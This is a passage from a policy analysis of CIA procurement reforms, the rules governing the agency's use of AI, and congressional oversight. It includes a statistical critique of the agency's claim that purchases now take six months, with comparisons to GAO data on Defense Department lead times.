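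An example with invented numbers shows the tradeoff. An agency can let five senior officials approve up to $50 million each per month, or 100 junior officials approve up to $2.5 million each. The total is $250 million a month either way. Suppose one official in 1,000 is dishonest and would steal the full limit for seven months before getting caught.

| | Five senior officials | 100 junior officials |
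|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one is dishonest | 0.5% | About 10% |
| Most that one thief could take | $350 million | $17.5 million |
| Average expected loss | $1.75 million | $1.75 million |

Delegating purchasing authority makes theft more likely, but it makes each theft smaller if spending limits are low and enforced. If an official can split a large purchase into small ones, or if the agency delegates authority without lowering the limits, the losses can be much larger. Small thefts may also go on for longer because nobody looks at them closely.

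More importantly, the person who requests a purchase should not also approve it, receive it and certify the bill. A small team in a hurry will be tempted to combine those jobs, especially if its work is secret and few people have access. The CIA's central vetting of suppliers would not help much here, because Rush's contractor could have been genuine.

The procurement chief has cut the number of reviews. If she dropped the one in which someone outside the program confirmed that the program existed, the agency has made another fraud easier. Internal checks matter even more for the confidential spending that needs only the director's certificate.

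### Which rules apply to the CIA's AI

Under rules the White House budget office set in April 2025, civilian agencies must publish lists of their AI uses and must apply minimum safeguards to those that could seriously affect people. The rules do not cover AI in national security systems, which include most of the systems the CIA runs, so the public has no comparable list for the agency.

President Joe Biden tried to fill this gap on October 24, 2024, with a national security memorandum on AI and an accompanying framework. The framework banned some uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. For "high-impact" uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train its users and keep a yearly inventory. An agency's chief AI officer could waive some of the safeguards.

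The framework prohibited agencies from issuing analysis based solely on AI output unless they warned readers clearly enough. This rule is relevant to the AI-generated intelligence report that Deputy Director Michael Ellis mentioned in April 2026. Published accounts disagree about how much people contributed to that report, so it would be useful to see how the CIA labeled it.

The framework may no longer apply as written. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the memorandum and ordered a review of all Biden's national security memorandums. In a second order three days later, he told officials to review actions taken under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind those that conflicted with the new policy. Neither order canceled the AI memorandum by name, but a president can change or withdraw such a document in secret and without asking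 Congress.

Laws are harder to undo. The intelligence authorization act that Congress passed in December 2022, which also opened the way for the CIA's prototype agreements, requires the Director of National Intelligence to set policies for how the agencies acquire, develop and use AI. These policies can be general, and agencies may keep the details classified. The House's bill for fiscal year 2027 also deals with AI and audits, but its provisions will bind the CIA only if they become law.

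Some older rules apply whatever tool an officer uses. The attorney general must approve the CIA's procedures for collecting, keeping and searching information about Americans. If a search would break those procedures when an analyst runs it, having a model run it makes it no more lawful. But a model can search far more records than a person can, so an auditor needs a log of the records it opened as well as its answers.

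### What Congress knows and what may change

The CIA told Congress about the October 2025 changes, but The Record's article on them quotes no member of Congress and does not say whether the agency told members before or after making them. Informing the congressional committees is a legal duty and does not mean they approved.

Members of Congress have had other reasons to ask about the CIA's controls. The Senate Intelligence Committee scheduled a closed briefing for June 9, 2026, soon after the Rush case became public. By then, The Washington Post's *CIA officer accused of stealing gold allegedly created fake ‘black box’ spy* (2026) had described the false program, citing people familiar with the investigation. Legis1, a site that follows Congress, linked the briefing to the case because of the timing, which is weak evidence, but at least one senator probably raised the case there.

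The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections will give them more power to question the CIA. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, they will choose the committee chairs, schedule the hearings and have the votes to issue subpoenas in any chamber where they hold the majority. In the current Congress, the House Intelligence Committee's *Rules of the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* list Rick Crawford, a Republican, as chairman and Jim Himes as the senior Democrat. Himes and his colleagues already attend classified briefings, so they may gain less in access than in control over the committee's agenda.

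Purchasing rules may not be a high priority for them. In *La CIA de John Ratcliffe à l'épreuve du tsunami démocrate des midterms* (2026), Intelligence Online expects Ratcliffe to face questions about his record at the agency and on Iran, his influence at the White House and the politicization of intelligence. Any of those would attract more attention than rules on who may sign which contract. The Rush case could change this, because a hearing on missing gold would naturally lead to questions about purchasing controls.

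If the CIA resists, the committees can put conditions on its budget. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the intelligence authorization bill for fiscal year 2008 would have blocked certain money for a classified program until every member of the oversight committees had access to information about it. President George W. Bush vetoed the bill in March 2008, mainly over its limits on interrogation. Trump could also veto a bill he disliked, so a Democratic majority would get further with conditions that some Republicans support, and protecting taxpayers from another Rush ought to be one of the easier ones to agree on.

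### What an overseer should ask for

The intelligence committees and the inspector general could judge much of the reform from records the CIA should already have:

- The full Acquisition Framework and the rules it replaced. Comparing them would show which reviews the agency dropped.
- A list of who can approve purchases and up to what amount, including any blanket approvals to limit competition.
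- The CIA's internal review of the Rush case, with an explanation of which checks failed and whether the Framework has since changed them.
- All payments charged to restricted programs since 2025, matched against the official register of those programs. A payment with no matching program needs an immediate explanation.
- The AI rules now in force at the agency, its inventory of high-impact uses, every waiver, and the test results behind each approval. The file on the first AI-generated report should be among them.
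- The written duties of the Directorate of Mission Systems and the Center for Cyber Intelligence. After the Vault 7 theft, the committees should want to know who can enforce security rules on the center's own networks.
- Complete files for a sample of purchases, from the original request to proof of delivery and payment.

The overseers should choose the sample of purchase files themselves. Ratcliffe counted nearly 400 acquisitions in six months. If 20 of 400 files had no proof of delivery, a random sample of 60 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. But the same sample would have only a 15% chance of including one particular fake purchase, so the overseers should also examine all the largest purchases and every one in which a contractor paid first and billed the government later.

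## Measuring whether purchases take six months

Every figure on how fast the CIA buys technology comes from its own officials, and the agency has published none of the records behind those figures. Outsiders can still compare the officials' statements, work out what the figures could mean, and look at what happened when other agencies tried to buy faster.

### A goal that became a result

In his June speech, Ratcliffe said that before he took office, the average time to acquire a new technology "at the enterprise level" was "as long as 24 months". A security assessment then took at least another nine months, and the whole process often took three years or longer. He said the agency was "moving towards our goal of completing most acquisitions within six months". He also credited the new approach with nearly 400 acquisitions in six months, which he said would previously have taken several years.

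The old figure is hard to interpret because it is described as an average, but "as long as" normally describes a maximum. Perhaps the average differed between offices and reached 24 months in the slowest. Amazon gives the old timeline as 12 to 24 months, so Ratcliffe may have described a range on stage. If a typical purchase took 18 months, reaching six months would be a smaller improvement than if it took 24.

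Six months was a goal in the prepared text, but some accounts of the speech turned it into a result:

| Account | Old timeline | What it reports about six months |
|---|---|---|
| Ratcliffe's prepared text | As long as 24 months, then at least nine for security | A goal the agency is moving towards |
| Bennet | Not given | A goal the agency is working toward |
| MeriTalk | Often three years or more | A goal, although the first sentence has the reforms reducing timelines to it |
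| FedScoop | Not given | The new rules are already delivering it for most purchases |
| The Record | Nearly three years | Roughly how long adopting a new technology now takes |
| Amazon | 12 to 24 months | Purchases now take less than that |

Just before he mentioned the goal, Ratcliffe said the agency had "dramatically shortened" its timelines, so a listener could reasonably mistake the six-month goal for the current timeline.

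The CIA later made the stronger claim itself. Fragogiannis, the procurement chief, spoke at the Intelligence & National Security Summit, held in Bethesda, Maryland, on August 26 and 27 (INSA, 2026). According to GovCIO Media, she said the agency had cut its average acquisition timeline from two to three years down to six months since she joined in November 2025. About eight weeks earlier, six months had still been a goal for "most" purchases.

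An agency can finish most of its purchases within six months and still average more than six. If 60 of 100 purchases take four months and the other 40 take 20 months, the average is 10.4 months. An average of exactly six months can also include very long waits, as when 90 purchases take one month and ten take 51 months.

### What the six months include

The CIA has not defined when the six months start or end. In February, it promised to shorten the time from a defined requirement to operating authority, which includes both the contract and the security authorization. In June, however, Ratcliffe used "acquire" for the 24 months before the security assessment. If he meant the same thing by "acquisitions" a few sentences later, the six months end before the assessment begins.

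If the agency now signs contracts in six months and the assessment still takes nine, an officer waits 15 months for the product. That would be less than half of the old 33 months, but two and a half times the six months in the goal. The wait could be closer to nine months if the security staff start work while the contract is still under negotiation.

The starting point matters just as much. In an invented example, an office asks for a translation program on January 1, and its managers approve the requirement on April 1. The agency asks companies for offers on June 1 and signs a contract on September 1. An official authorizes the program on March 1 of the next year, and officers start using it on May 1. All four of these lead times are correct:

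| Start | End | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Request for offers | Signed contract | 3 months |
| Approved requirement | Signed contract | 5 months |
| Approved requirement | Authority to operate | 11 months |
| Office's first request | First use | 16 months |

The agency could truthfully report that this purchase met a six-month goal, and the officers who waited 16 months could truthfully disagree.

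It is also unclear what counts as an acquisition. The word could mean a new system for the whole agency or 50 more licenses for a program officers already use. Ratcliffe's old figure applies to technology "at the enterprise level", but he did not limit the 400 acquisitions that way. Renewals and small orders may have taken only weeks under the old rules too. If they made up 300 of the 400, the agency bought 100 new products in the period.

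How an agency measures lead time can greatly change the result. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy (2021), the White House office that sets purchasing policy, issued a standard method. When an order uses an existing contract with prices already agreed and nothing left to negotiate, the clock starts on the day the agency places the order, so the lead time is zero. Nothing public shows whether the CIA counts such orders or how it times them.

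### Why a count does not measure speed

Four hundred purchases in six months is about 67 a month. That rate measures output, which can be high even if each purchase takes years. Similarly, a university can award 1,000 degrees every spring even though each degree takes four years.

Little's law, named for the operations researcher John Little, gives the exact relationship. Over a long enough period, the average number of purchases in progress equals the number completed per month multiplied by the average lead time in months:

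open purchases = completions per month × average lead time

The same rule applies to a shop. If 20 customers arrive every hour and each stays half an hour, the shop has 10 customers in it on average.

An agency that completes 67 purchases a month has about 2,200 open at any time if each takes 33 months, and about 400 if each takes six. It finishes about 400 purchases every half year in both cases, so Ratcliffe's count is consistent with both. Estimating how long the CIA's purchases take also requires knowing how many it has open. If it were steadily finishing 67 a month and had 1,000 open, for instance, the average purchase would take about 15 months.

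Ratcliffe's remark that the 400 purchases "previously would have taken several years" does not settle the matter, because he may have meant only that each one used to take that long. An agency with a 33-month process that started 400 purchases on the same day would finish them almost three years later, even if it finished hundreds of others in the meantime.

He may instead have meant that the CIA used to complete far fewer purchases. If 400 used to take three years, the old rate was about 11 a month. At that rate, an agency with a 33-month process would have about 370 purchases open at a time. A push to finish those open purchases could therefore account for nearly all of the 400, even though they began under the old rules and some had taken years. Because the agency could clear that backlog only once, the next six months would show whether the higher rate would last.

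Little's law applies to a reasonably stable process, and the CIA's purchasing process was changing. The law is therefore a reason not to treat the count as evidence that the agency sped up its purchases, but it is not proof that the agency failed to do so.

The six-month period that ended with the speech started around New Year, about 40 days before the CIA announced its new purchasing rules. MeriTalk nevertheless credited all 400 purchases to those rules, and FedScoop dated them to the months since the launch. If the agency made all 400 after the announcement, it averaged about 86 a month. It may also have used the new rules internally before announcing them.

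### Why early results look too good

The CIA announced the rules on February 9, 2026, and Ratcliffe spoke 141 days later, on June 30. Any purchase that began after the announcement and finished by the speech therefore took less than five months. Purchases that began after the announcement but were still unfinished had not yet run long enough to miss the six-month goal.

Suppose the agency began 100 purchases on the day of the announcement. Forty of them are simple and take four months, and the other 60 take 20 months. The results look very different on the day of the speech and after everything has finished:

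| | Finished by June 30 | All 100 purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 40 | 100 |
| Share completed within six months | 100% | 40% |
| Median lead time | 4 months | 20 months |

The median is the middle value when purchases are ordered from fastest to slowest. An official who looked only at finished purchases could truthfully report on June 30 that all of them had met the six-month goal, even though the agency would end up missing it for most of its purchases.

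Medical researchers face the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They keep those patients in the calculation and record how long each has survived so far. A purchasing office can do the same with unfinished purchases. On June 30, the office would have reported that 40% of the purchases had finished and that the median was longer than 141 days. On August 9, six months after the announcement, it would have known it had missed the goal.

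Fragogiannis's August figure may have a milder form of this bias. A purchase that began after she joined the agency and ended before the summit took no more than about ten months. If her average covers only those purchases, it leaves out every slow one that was still in progress.

Her average may instead cover every purchase the agency finished recently, including those left over from the old process, which would make it more impressive. If one purchase in ten had taken 30 months, the other nine would have to average about 3.3 months to bring the overall average down to six. The average alone does not show whether the CIA achieved this through many quick orders or through a real change in how it buys new products.

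### Lead times at other agencies

The best public data come from the Defense Department. *Defense Contracts* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, covers contracts and orders worth more than $250,000 in fiscal years 2019 to 2022. It measures the time from the request for offers to the signed contract, which excludes earlier planning and everything after the signature, including delivery and security authorization. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy extended the same definition to civilian agencies in 2021.

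The Defense Innovation Unit, which also buys commercial technology, is a closer match for what the CIA wants to do. It counts time from the day a company submits a proposal. GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) examined how long the unit took to award prototype agreements between fiscal years 2016 and 2023. A 1995 GAO report gives average times to award for ordinary federal technology contracts.

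| Purchases | Period | Clock | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department, all above $250,000 | Fiscal year 2022 | Request for offers to signature | Median 32 days |
| Defense Department, $50 million or more | Fiscal year 2022 | Same | Median 255 days |
| Defense Innovation Unit prototypes | Fiscal years 2016–2023 | Proposal to award | Average about 172 days |
| Federal technology contracts under $250,000 | 1995 report | Time to award | Average 158 days |
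| Federal technology contracts of $25 million or more | 1995 report | Time to award | Average 669 days |
| CIA | August 2026 claim | Not defined | Average six months |

The Defense Department's median of 32 days is far shorter than six months, but most of its purchases were orders under existing contracts. Over the four years, the median was 21 days for orders, 97 for new stand-alone contracts, and 179 for new contracts that set the terms for later orders. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the military, recorded the same start and end date for almost 90% of its orders, many of which it places with the help of automated systems. If the CIA's 400 acquisitions include many orders like these, an average of six months would be unremarkable.

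Six months would be fast for a large new system, however. The Defense Department's median for stand-alone contracts worth $250 million or more was 322 days. The CIA's old 24 months is close to the 669 days, or 22 months, that GAO found for large federal technology contracts in 1995. Purchasing law has changed a lot since then, but Ratcliffe's description of the old process is believable for large purchases.

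The most useful comparison is with the Defense Innovation Unit, which has needed about six months just to sign an agreement. Getting from a stated requirement to an authorized product in the same time would be an exceptional result for the CIA, so the claim needs better evidence than an undefined average.

The Defense Department's figures also show that purchasing can get faster overall while the largest purchases get slower. The median time for all purchases above $250,000 fell from 41 days in fiscal year 2019 to 32 in 2022, but the median for those worth at least $50 million rose from 185 days to 255. Smaller purchases were so much more numerous that they determined the overall median. The CIA's average could likewise improve while its most important systems took longer to buy.

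People can misstate even a carefully defined figure when they repeat it. The Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* gives an average of 31 days for competitive defense contracts over the four years, citing GAO's study. In GAO's table, 31 days is the median for fiscal year 2022 alone.

Flexible buying methods make the start date harder to record. The Defense Innovation Unit often publishes a broad description of a problem and lets companies propose solutions. Some agencies keep such invitations open for long periods. According to an article in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #108*, federal data then do not show whether a proposal arrived after a day or a year. The article recommends recording the date of each proposal. The CIA would need a similar rule for companies that approach it through its vendor portal, since those purchases may have no request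 for offers.

### Missing the target

From June 2016 to December 2018, the Defense Innovation Unit took 187 days to award a prototype contract, against a goal of 60, Federal News Network reported. The goal later became 60 to 90 days. In fiscal year 2023, the average was 197 days (Edwards, 2024, *Defense Innovation Unit Transitioned 10 Commercial Prototypes to DOD Users*).

GAO found that 85% of the unit's awards from fiscal years 2016 to 2023 took longer than 90 days. Officials studied the reasons and considered changing the target, but kept it as an ideal they did not expect to reach soon. An ambitious target can still be useful because it gives staff a reason to question each delay. But the unit took about twice as long as it wanted, even with flexible contracting powers, experienced people and strong political support.

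Its record is at least public enough for outsiders to see the failure. The target has a starting point, an end point and a number of days, and GAO could compare it with the date of every award. The CIA's goal is six months, with no defined starting point or end point.

In December 2017, the Defense Department told Congress that it was working to cut the time to award contracts for major weapons by as much as half. GAO found the following year that the department had no baseline for measuring the cut. The CIA may have one, but Ratcliffe described it only as the time before he was sworn in. INSA reported that the agency's procurement office was already trying to streamline purchases in 2021, so some of the improvement may have come before he took office.

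### Cost, competition and delivery

Buying faster is worth little if the agency pays too much or gets something nobody can use. The Defense Department's experience with other transactions, the flexible agreements that the CIA began using in 2024, suggests some of the risks. The department committed more than $16 billion to prototypes under these agreements in fiscal year 2024, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). GAO warned that the agreements' flexibility could reduce oversight of contractors' costs, but it did not measure whether the government paid more.

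Of 18 weapon programs that GAO examined, ten planned to switch to standard contracts when they moved from prototypes to production. Officials said these contracts gave them a better view of the contractor's costs and made overpayment less likely. The CIA could likewise use a flexible agreement for a trial and a stricter contract for a large purchase. It would then have to count the time spent on the second contract as part of its lead time.

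A quick agreement also cannot fix a weak product. The Army gave Microsoft a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for an augmented-reality headset, which displays digital information over a soldier's view. Hardware and software problems delayed the headset, and the Army later cut back the program and planned a new competition. The flexible agreement may not have caused these problems. Defense officials told GAO that even a well-written agreement cannot make up for poor planning.

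The evidence on whether competition slows purchases is mixed. The Congressional Research Service notes that competition takes time and that seeking more of it may bring diminishing benefits. But in the Defense Department's figures, the median lead time for competitive purchases fell from 42 days to 31 between fiscal years 2019 and 2022, while the median for noncompetitive ones only fell from 36 to 35. The competitive purchases may have been simpler, so this does not prove that competition saves time, but it does show that an agency can speed up its ordinary purchases without giving up competition. Lead times grew for competitive contracts worth more than $50 million.

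How quickly a contract is signed is a poor measure of delivery. According to its own website, the Defense Innovation Unit awarded 90 prototype contracts and moved ten commercial products into military use in fiscal year 2023. The ten products came from earlier contracts, so the two numbers do not give a success rate, but the unit's record looks different depending on whether one counts signed contracts or usable products.

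Prototype work at the unit normally takes another 12 to 24 months after the award. By the end of fiscal year 2023, 51% of the projects with a completed prototype had led to a production contract or agreement. Doug Beck, then the unit's director, told a House committee that the rate had reached 56% by the end of fiscal year 2024. A rate of about half is not necessarily bad, since a unit whose prototypes all succeeded would probably be avoiding difficult problems. Moving from a completed prototype to production can also take years. Companies completed two prototypes of a small underwater drone in 2019, and the Navy signed a production contract for one of them in 2023. Making the original award a few months sooner would have made little difference to the sailors waiting for the drone.

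The Defense Department often cannot tell how well its fast purchases turn out. GAO found that the department did not systematically track which prototypes under flexible agreements had led to standard production contracts. GAO also recommended that the Defense Innovation Unit set measurable targets. In May 2025, the unit said it planned to include them in its fiscal year 2026 assessment, and GAO still listed the recommendation as open after that. The CIA could avoid this gap by deciding what to record while its rules are still new.

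### A fair test

The CIA should follow every purchase that began in one quarter to the end, including those it later cancels. It should measure the time from when an office first submits a written request to when officers can use the product for its intended job on the intended network. It should also record when the contract was signed and when the product received authority to operate, so it can see how long each stage took.

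Four results would then give a good picture of the process:

- The share of purchases in use within six months, which tests Ratcliffe's goal directly.
- The median lead time, which shows how long a typical purchase takes.
- The 90th percentile, meaning the time by which 90 of every 100 purchases are in use. This reveals whether a fast median hides a group of very slow purchases.
- The share of delivered products that officers still use a year later, which discourages the agency from quickly buying things nobody needs.

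New products need separate results from renewals and orders under existing contracts. An invented quarter with 200 purchases shows why:

| Type | Purchases begun | In use within six months | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals and orders | 140 | 133 (95%) | 1 month | 4 months |
| New products | 60 | 12 (20%) | 14 months | 30 months |
| All purchases | 200 | 145 (73%) | 2 months | 20 months |

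This agency could announce that it completes most acquisitions within six months, with a median of two months. But a start-up with a new product would have only a one-in-five chance of seeing officers use it within six months.

April through June 2026 is the first full quarter after the announcement. The last purchases begun in that quarter will reach the six-month mark at the end of December, so the CIA could calculate the first result in January 2027. The 90th percentile may take much longer to calculate because the agency has to wait for the slow purchases to finish. It could compare these purchases with ones that began in the first quarter of 2023, nearly all of which should have finished by now, even under the old process.

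Staff will be tempted to make the numbers look better once managers care about them. An office could delay submitting a request until it has chosen a supplier, or declare a program in use after one person logs in. Reviewers could check a sample of purchases for emails or budget requests from before the official start date, and compare the number of people using each product with the number who were supposed to get it. Some tools are for a single operation, so the office should state at the start how long it expects to need them. Otherwise a successful tool would be counted as a failure when the operation ended and people stopped using it.

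The same records could also include how many companies made offers for each purchase and how the final price compared with the original estimate. If lead times fell while the number of offers dropped and prices rose, the agency would have achieved some of that speed by spending more public money.

Secrecy is a weak reason to keep all of this from the public. Percentages and medians don't identify any supplier, product or operation, and CIA officials have already disclosed a count and an average. If publishing all the figures seemed too risky, the agency could give the full results to the congressional intelligence committees and publish only the share of new products in use within six months.
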